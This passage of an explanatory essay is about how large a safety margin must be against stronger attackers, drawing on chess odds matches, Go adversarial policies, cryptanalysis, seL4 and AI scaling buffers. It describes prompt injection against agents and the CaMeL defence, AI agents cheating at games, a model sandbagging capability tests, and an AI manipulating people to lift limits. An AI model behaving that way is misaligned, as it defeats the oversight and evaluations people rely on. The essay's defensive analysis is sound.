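| 100 times | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.05 |

At first the extra speed helps Paddy, because Brian's search still covers only a fraction of the bugs. With a thousandfold speed-up, Brian has found almost all of them, and there is only about a 5% chance that Paddy has one left to use. The speed-ups are illustrations rather than forecasts. The last row also assumes that Brian repairs a million bugs in a year and that programmers add no new ones.

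Repairing flaws is already slower than finding them. When Anthropic published its assessment, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Professional reviewers checked the most severe reports by hand before sending them on, partly to avoid overloading volunteer developers. Models can help by sorting reports, removing duplicates and drafting repairs, but someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break the software.

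Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. The two documented exploits each took less than a day, so an organisation that installs updates once a month can be exposed for weeks. Carlini and colleagues advise automatic updates and faster releases.

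Some defenders have started using AI models to find flaws in their own systems. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from across government used the models to look for flaws in public government code and fix them. It warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find and fix real flaws. AISI tried several models on a test copy of its own systems, and all of them found something worth repairing.

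These gains go to organisations that can change their software. A factory may run a controller whose manufacturer has closed, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine to update it. Finding flaws faster in such equipment helps only the attacker, and the owner has to rely on segmentation to block access to it.

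## How large a margin must be to offset a gap in ability

As AI improves, attackers may become far more capable than the people who designed the defences. Designers might try to compensate with a larger margin, but some writers argue that no margin would be large enough. Board games allow a partial test of this claim, because players can measure both a gap in ability and the handicap that offsets it.

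### The gate in the desert

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. In *AI safety mindset*, he imagines a computer that takes a dangerous action only if it receives a 20-character password. Its builder has locked it in a fortress and proved mathematically that it answers only "Yep" or "Nope". A security expert works out the password anyway by timing the answers. The program checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly.

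A 20-character password in which each character can be any of 95 symbols has about 4 × 10³⁹ possible values. An attacker who can find the characters one by one needs at most 1,900 different guesses. Even repeating each guess 500 times to remove noise takes fewer than a million attempts. Doubling the password's length would square the number of possibilities but only double the number of guesses he needs. Yudkowsky compares such a defence to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert. Making the gate 200 metres high doesn't help, because an attacker will walk round it.

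MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, explains why it is hard to rule out routes an attacker could use. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one.

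Yudkowsky argues that designers can strengthen only the routes of attack they have thought of. A more capable opponent can think of others, which a margin on the known routes doesn't protect. Designers can't be reassured by their own failure to find a way in, because that may only show the limits of their imagination. If the gap in ability is like that between a mouse and a human, he thinks security is unobtainable and that people would struggle to know if they had it. He concludes that the main defence has to be an AI that doesn't want to cause harm.

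In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that some margins are tiny to begin with. A nuclear reactor runs steadily when each splitting atom causes, on average, exactly one more to split. According to the book's online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the reactor explodes if this average rises by about 0.65%. Below that threshold, the reaction depends on a few neutrons that emerge seconds late, which gives operators time to respond.

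The physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 ran it safely on a narrow margin because they had predicted its behaviour in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast them with someone who piles up ten times as much uranium to see if anything profitable happens. A narrow margin can therefore be enough if designers understand what determines it. The space shuttle's O-rings, by contrast, failed despite a supposed safety factor of three.

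Yudkowsky's argument is about routes that nobody foresaw. A more capable opponent may also exploit known routes more heavily, by guessing more passwords or finding more bugs of a familiar kind. A larger margin does help against this, and its effect is sometimes measurable. Chess is a good place to measure it because the rules define every legal move.

### Giving a grandmaster a knight

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict scores. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should score, on average,

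E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points predicts a score of 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 predicts 0.99. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the leading chess program, Stockfish, at about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached. At that gap, the best player in history would expect less than one point from 100 games. (This is only a rough guide, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.)

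A chess program can give a human a margin by starting without one of its pieces, which players call giving odds. The developers of Leela, an open-source program, have made versions specifically for playing at odds. In the table, "3+2" means the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Date | Human player | Leela starts without | Time | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
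| March 2024 | David Navara, about 2690 | Knight | 3+2 | 4.5–1.5 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang, 2687 | Knight | 3+2 | 2–8 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | Players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | Queen | 1+0 | 83–363 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, 2473 | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
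| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players averaging 2166 | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | Queen (the human gives up a knight) | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Many of these results come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers. He reported Benjamin's and Caruana's matches in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), and Nakamura's in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Kaufman has an interest in the programs' success, but the games are on a public website. The samples are small, and some of the players were playing partly to entertain an audience.

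The first two matches show how quickly a tested margin can become far too small. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* gives Liang's rating as 2687, almost the same as Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that the developers replaced a general-purpose network with one trained for odds games between the two matches. Navara scored 75% in his 3+2 games in March, and Liang scored 20% in December. By the Elo formula, the humans' results fell by the equivalent of about 430 rating points after the change, although six and ten games are too few for a precise figure.

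The margin needed also depends on how well the opponent exploits human mistakes. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, describes playing ten games against Stockfish when it started without its queen. He lost only one. He traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, he began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. After each side has lost 20 points, the count is 19 against 10, nearly double.

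Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it tends not to set traps in a lost position. The odds versions of Leela instead avoid trades and keep the position complicated. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a human needs almost the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against the queen-odds version in blitz. An amateur who tested a queen's advantage on Stockfish would badly overestimate how much it helps against Leela.

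Having more time to think helped the human players more than getting an extra rook instead of an extra knight. In blitz games with rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, Leela performed like a player rated 2909. In the Jerusalem games, it still moved at blitz speed but the humans had 90 minutes, and its performance fell almost 600 points to 2321. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a fair match needs a human rated about 2600 with an extra knight or about 2400 with an extra rook, a difference of about 200 points.

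Even with plenty of time, the humans had to play almost perfectly to win. Nobody won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem with a Stockfish accuracy below 97%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters failed before Xiong won the blitz challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight.

These matches show that a large enough margin can offset a very large gap in ability, at least when both sides have to follow the rules. But if the margin only makes the match even, the stronger side still wins half the time, which would be a disaster for a bank or a weapons store. Ignoring draws, a defender who starts at break-even and wants to lose only one game in 1,000 needs another 1,200 rating points. At that rate, the defender would have a 90% chance of surviving 100 attacks. Starting with an extra rook instead of an extra knight adds only 200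 of those points.

### Beating a much stronger Go program

KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), although human amateurs can easily beat it.

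The best-known version of the attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones round a small enemy group, and then encloses the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. It lost even when it searched up to ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

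A 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so the attacking program would have to be rated about 600 points above KataGo, which is itself far above any amateur. Yet amateurs beat the attacking program, so no single scale of ability can fit all three results. This supports Yudkowsky's view that strength on familiar routes gives little protection on an unfamiliar one. It also shows that the attacker need not be more capable overall, although Wang and colleagues did need a copy of KataGo to practise against.

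KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained their attacker, which then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer added positions from the new attack to the training, but another variant trained by the researchers won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

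The repairs probably made the attack harder, since the attacker's win rate fell well below 97%. But at a 56% win rate per game, an attacker who needs only one win and can play twice succeeds 81% of the time. A person can easily see how to answer these attacks on the board, so the difficulty was in getting KataGo to recognise the whole class of positions rather than just the examples it was trained on.

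### What the board leaves out

Nobody can convert an extra knight in chess into a number of guards or firewalls, because games omit much of what decides a real attack. Both chess players see the whole board, whereas an intruder may not know where the alarms are and a defender may not know that an attack has begun. Chess players also take turns, but a real attacker may make thousands of moves before anyone responds, or may have to wait months for a part to arrive or an employee to open a door.

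Kaufman mentions a strong grandmaster who played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one. The loser of a blitz game can immediately start another, but a burglar whom the police catch on the first attempt can't keep trying.

An attacker can also act outside any set of rules. Stuxnet raised the pressure in Iran's centrifuges and falsified the readings. *CheatBench* (2026) uses board games to test whether AI agents look for wins outside normal play. The agents start from favourable positions against Stockfish or KataGo and have an hour and six restarts. Besides making moves, they can open files and send requests to other software. The instructions don't explicitly forbid help from a chess or Go engine, so an agent that can't find the winning move could try to get it from one, which is a skill that Elo ratings don't measure.

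### Buffers below dangerous capabilities

AI developers face a related problem when they decide how close a model may come to a dangerous ability before they strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called this gap a safety buffer. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It intended the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level.

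The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. A model that only just passed one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next. That margin is small enough that if users found a prompting method worth a doubling of compute, the model would already be past the dangerous level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which is far easier to change than a physical property such as the strength of steel.

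A buffer can also refer to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a model becomes dangerous when it can handle 40-hour tasks, a fourfold buffer puts the warning at ten hours. If the length doubles every four months, the model reaches 20 hours after four months and 40 hours after eight. In general, a buffer of factor B lasts

T × log₂(B)

where T is the doubling time. A sixteenfold buffer lasts 16 months, so squaring the buffer only doubles the time. If T falls to three months, the fourfold buffer lasts six months instead of eight.

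The company also needs time to notice the warning and act on it. If it tests every three months, it may discover the crossing three months late, leaving only five of the eight months to act. If new safeguards take a year to build, it has to allow for 15 months in total, so the buffer must be about thirteenfold.

A fourfold buffer is a sensible margin against steady progress, but only if the tests measure what the model can really do. A model that deliberately performed at a quarter of its true level would use up the whole buffer before the first warning.

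MIRI's dialogue suggests a way to avoid guessing how fast an AI system will improve. The developers measure its improvement and, once the gain passes a set limit, automatically suspend it until a person approves the next step. The system then stops whether the gain took a year or a millisecond, but only if the measurement is right.

### Defences that do not depend on foreseeing the route

If the password computer in Yudkowsky's story had locked itself after ten wrong passwords, the attacker could not have made his million attempts. The builder wouldn't have needed to know about timing attacks, because a limit on attempts blocks every method that needs many of them. Yudkowsky's expert recommends such limits for much the same reason.

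Intelligence can reduce the number of attempts an attack needs, but it can't supply information that the attacker has no way to obtain. Yudkowsky himself describes an AI system that can send out only 20 bits, at fixed times. Twenty bits can express only 1,048,576 different messages, however intelligent the sender is. He warns that the hardware might leak more, for example through radio waves from its memory chips. That is a good reason to doubt the 20-bit limit, but an engineer can investigate a radio leak without being as clever as the AI.

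The MIRI dialogue also concedes that the difference in intelligence doesn't matter if a system has no way to misbehave, and gives password files as an example. A designer might encrypt the file and hide seven keys in different places, but an attacker who can read the whole disk will find all of them. A better system stores only the output of a one-way function applied to each password. Recovering a well-chosen password from that output is impractical, so even an attacker who steals the file can't log in with it, and the designer doesn't have to predict how the attacker will get to the disk.

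Similar reasoning applies to the choice between many weak layers and one strong one. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state that uses unknown flaws, so OscarD prefers one highly secure layer. OscarD also gives two reasons to keep several layers. Even a careful case for a single strong layer may contain a mistake, and a weak layer can still delay an attacker or raise an alarm.

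Pablo Restrepo, an amateur chess player with a Lichess rating of about 2080, tried something like a hard barrier against Leela. He reported his results in the discussion that followed Kaufman's account of Nakamura's rook-odds match. Playing under the same 3+2 time limit, he locked the pawns together so that neither side could easily break through. In two games he then moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He drew five of his 14 games, as many as Nakamura, and lost the other nine. Blocking the position left Leela with fewer tactics to use, which helped because Restrepo had no hope of foreseeing them.

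Yudkowsky's examples are convincing evidence that designers overlook routes of attack, but they don't establish that every system has an overlooked route. Each example involves a particular flaw, and most of these flaws have a known remedy. His claim that security against a superintelligence is unobtainable therefore goes further than his evidence. Still, a defender who relies on a limit has to show that it holds, and a more capable opponent will look for any way to remove it.

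An attacker can often get around a safety margin by manipulating a person. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can talk to people could probably manipulate them, since nobody can guarantee that a human brain is secure. A limit of ten password attempts gives little protection if the attacker can persuade an administrator to raise it. The designer can make this harder by requiring several people to approve any change, or rule it out by building the limit into hardware that no one can adjust remotely.

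## Barriers that have held, and the assumptions under which they fail

A limit on password attempts is useless once an attacker has copied an encrypted file, because he can try keys on his own computers for as long as he likes. Cryptographers therefore choose keys with so many possible values that nobody could try them all.

### What one more bit buys

Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

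Lengthening a cipher's key adds far more work for an attacker than for the defender. AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key gives the defender about 40% more work, but trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ times as long. Twenty extra bits cancel a millionfold increase in the attacker's speed. By contrast, doubling the strength of a steel rope takes about twice as much steel and only doubles the force an attacker needs to break it.

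Even steady exponential growth in computing power uses up this margin slowly. If the attacker's speed doubled every year, the time needed to search all 128-bit keys would take 43 years to fall from 10¹³ years to one year. Making the key 43 bits longer would add another 43 years. But these numbers apply only to an attacker who has to try keys one after another, and cryptographers worry more about shortcuts.

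### Seven rounds out of ten

The US standards institute NIST adopted the AES cipher in 2001. In each round, it replaces every byte using a fixed table, mixes the bytes together and adds material from the key. Researchers measure the safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The figures below for the effort needed to attack five and six rounds come from *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026).

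| Rounds of AES-128 | Operations in the best published attack | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 2¹⁶ | Far less than a microsecond |
| 6 | About 2⁴⁰ | About a microsecond |
| 7 | About 2⁸⁹ to 2⁹¹ | 25 to 100 years |
| 10 (the full cipher) | About 2¹²⁶ | 3 trillion years |

The safety factor in rounds is only 10/7, or 1.43, slightly less than an aeroplane's 1.5. It is still a large margin because each round multiplies the work of an attack by an enormous factor. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes an attack on all ten rounds that takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key. Later versions have improved on it very little.

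The seven-round figure dates from July 2026, when researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to improve an attack from 2013. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that the older attack compared a set of values with a huge precomputed table. It repeated this 256 times, once for each possible value of one key byte, because that byte changes every value v in the set to s²v ⊕ s, where s is unknown and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The model found a fingerprint of the whole set that stays the same for every s, so one comparison replaces 256. Together with other savings, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

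Nobody can run the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key. Transmitting those blocks at a terabyte a second would take 20 trillion years. The researchers tested the parts separately and ran the whole attack only on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key, so the speed-up is an estimate.

### Better mathematics

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 160 bits. Software used these fingerprints to check that nobody had altered a document or certificate. An attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint can get someone to approve one and then substitute the other. Finding such a pair by chance takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a method that needed about 2⁶⁹. In 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files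 with the same fingerprint after about 2⁶³ calculations, over 100,000 times fewer than by chance. The twelve years between these two results gave careful organisations time to replace SHA-1.

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key that was meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition. Each user published the result of a secret calculation, along with extra points on a curve that the other side needed. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru combined these points with a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. Their program broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core, and the largest in less than a day. Longer keys couldn't restore SIKE's security, because they no longer made the attack exponentially harder.

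A security level stated in bits may therefore reflect only the least efficient attack. A research institute in Abu Dhabi once offered prizes for breaking McEliece encryption with various settings, and labelled each challenge by the work a simple search would take. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a new method, discovered through experiments with AI, that solved the 2²⁵² challenge in about six minutes on a laptop. The method works only for certain settings. Most recent attacks of this general type would still take more than 2²⁵⁶ operations against Classic McEliece, the version that is now an international standard.

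### New machines

RSA, the encryption method in the server-timing attack described earlier, is secure only if it is hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find them efficiently. Such a machine doesn't exist yet, but estimates of the size it would need have dropped sharply.

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), Gidney and Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size, would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney cut this to under a million, though the calculation would take up to a week. Both estimates assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so most of the qubits correct errors. In February 2026, the start-up Iceberg Quantum published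 an estimate of under 100,000 qubits, using error-correcting codes that require connections between distant qubits.

Longer RSA keys would help very little against a quantum computer. By Gidney's figures, doubling the key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits roughly doubles the number of error-corrected qubits needed, from 1,399 to 2,692, and increases the number of the most demanding operations about sixfold, from 6.5 billion to 40 billion. By comparison, doubling the length of a 128-bit AES key multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 2¹²⁸.

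AES is much less exposed. Grover's algorithm, from 1996, would let a quantum computer search 2¹²⁸ keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the steps must run one after another. At a million steps a second, the search would take more than 400,000 years. Using a 256-bit key restores the original margin.

An eavesdropper can record RSA-protected messages now and decrypt them when a large enough quantum computer exists. A secret that has to last 20 years therefore needs protection against the computers of 20 years from now. NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. No one knows of an efficient quantum method for solving these problems.

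### What AI has broken so far

Until 2026, AI models had mostly found faults in cryptographic software rather than in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this has changed. The most important case is HAWK, a signature scheme that was one of nine candidates left in a NIST competition.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that HAWK would lose half its security bits if anyone found an extra symmetry in its lattice. Mythos Preview found one after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the smaller proposed version and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the larger. Both are still impractical to attack, and the designers could have restored the margin by doubling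 the key size. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so they withdrew it a day after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic recovered working keys for a small practice version, so the result is much easier to check than the one on AES.

Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested five models on 191 cryptanalysis tasks. The models broke 14 full-strength schemes for which the team knew of no practical attack. Only two had flaws in the design itself, while two had gaps in their specifications and ten had errors in the published code. One design flaw was in SpoC, a rejected candidate that skipped a scrambling step for empty messages, so two queries were enough to reveal its 128-bit key. No model reproduced the SIKE attack within the time limit.

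In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green gives a reason why ciphers like AES may resist attack better than public-key methods such as RSA and HAWK. A cipher's designers can make it as messy as they like, while a public-key method needs a neat mathematical structure with a hidden way back, and only a handful of these are known. The argument is plausible but doesn't guarantee that ciphers will resist attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reduced an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a standard cipher for small devices, from 2⁸⁶ operations to under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, and Anthropic was still checking the details when it announced the result.

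In November 2026, there were rumours that AI had broken RSA. What Anthropic actually published was a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions, as Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports. It is therefore far worse than trying keys at random, although researchers may improve it. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

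The panel advised organisations to combine methods that rely on different mathematics. About 70% of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method. Where the two are combined, an attacker with an ordinary computer has to break both. An attacker with a large quantum computer can break the older method, so only ML-KEM still protects the traffic.

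Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they didn't name the systems. A US official said the warning concerned a discovery other than Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. No published result from an AI system makes a standard cipher practical to break, but outsiders can't yet judge the unpublished ones.

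### A kernel with a proof

Software can also have a hard barrier if someone proves that it contains no errors of a certain kind. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines of code that Australian researchers verified in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years and ran to some 200,000 lines, which a computer checked step by step.

The researchers first wrote a mathematical specification of everything the kernel should do. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, whatever input it receives. This rules out faults such as buffer overflows and crashes in the kernel. Later proofs showed that the specification keeps programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission, and that for some processors the compiled machine code matches the C code.

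In Anderson's example of two people searching for bugs, the small attacker wins because a million bugs remain. A proof is meant to rule out every bug of the relevant kind, so that extra searching gains him nothing. In a test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, professional attackers started with full control of a Linux system aboard an unmanned helicopter. They could crash that system but couldn't escape the compartment in which seL4 confined it.

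The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as their manuals describe, that the start-up code and some short hardware-specific routines are correct, and that devices such as network cards can't write to memory on their own. Rowhammer violates the assumption about memory. The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel, so an email program can still be faulty. It also doesn't catch mistakes in the specification.

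### Attacks outside the proof

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, then the standard protection for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret, and KRACK did not disprove that result.

The device installs the key when it receives the third message, then replies with the fourth. An attacker within radio range blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter. Since the key and the counter together determine the keystream that encrypts each packet, the device now encrypts new packets with a keystream it has already used. An attacker who knows what one packet said can work out the keystream and read the other packet that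 used it.

The attacker never learns the key, so a longer key would not have stopped the attack. The proof did not describe when a device should install the key, or what happens if the device installs it twice. Software makers fixed the problem with a small change that makes devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use.

Spectre, an attack that Paul Kocher and other researchers published in January 2018, violates an assumption about processors. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues on that prediction before the check has finished. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. The attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests a position far outside the list. Before the check fails, the processor reads a secret byte from that position and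 loads one of 256 places in memory, chosen by that byte's value.

The processor cancels the results, but the place it loaded remains in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte. The program's check was correct, and a proof about the program would still be valid, because the leak occurs in cancelled steps that don't count as part of the program's execution. seL4's proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes such timing leaks. Processor makers and programmers have since added countermeasures, many of which slow programs down.

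### Limiting what an AI agent can do with data

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in emails or web pages, and an AI agent may follow them when it reads the text. Many defences try to detect these instructions, but this works only until the attacker finds a wording that gets through.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that doesn't depend on detecting attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send them to Bob at the address they contain. One language model sees only this request and writes a short program with the necessary steps, so text hidden in the notes can't change those steps. A second model reads the notes to extract the address, but it can't send emails or use any other tool.

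An attacker could still plant a false address in the notes. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its source and who may see it, and ordinary software checks these labels before each action. If notes may go only to people who attended the meeting, the software blocks an email to the false address or asks the user to approve it. Like a hardwired trip in a chemical plant, the check doesn't need to recognise an attack, so rewording the hidden instruction makes no difference.

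On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It typically used almost three times as much text. CaMeL is a poor fit for tasks that the agent can't plan in advance. For example, if the user asks it to do whatever an email requests, the planning model would have to read the email.

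The guarantees also leave some attacks possible. Hidden text can still make the second model write a false summary, which the user may believe. Someone has to write the rules, and if the system asks for approval too often, users may approve everything. Information can also leak through side channels. For example, if the program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

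*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and that Python's flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. The comparison with seL4 supports this advice, because CaMeL's guarantees depend on the software that runs the programs and checks the labels, and nobody has verified that software as thoroughly as the seL4 kernel.

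### The barriers and their assumptions

| Barrier | How the cost of attack grows | Main assumptions | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | Doubles with each key bit | No large shortcut; the key doesn't leak | No practical attack on the full cipher; some implementations leak keys |
| SHA-1 | By chance, doubles with every two bits of fingerprint | No faster way to find matching files | Better mathematics led to a forged pair in 2017 |
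| SIKE | Designers expected exponential growth, but it was far slower | The extra published points are harmless | Better mathematics broke it in about an hour in 2022 |
| RSA-2048 | On a quantum computer, about sixfold when key length doubles | No large quantum computer; no fast way to factor | Only on paper; some implementations leak keys |
| seL4 | More attempts don't help against what the proof covers | Sound hardware, correct start-up code, right specification | No known break of the proved properties; Rowhammer and Spectre attack the hardware beneath |
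| WPA2 handshake | More attempts don't reveal the key | Devices install each key only once | KRACK made devices reuse a keystream |
| CaMeL | Rewording doesn't help against a correct rule | Correct rules and software; careful approval by users | False summaries and side channels remain possible |
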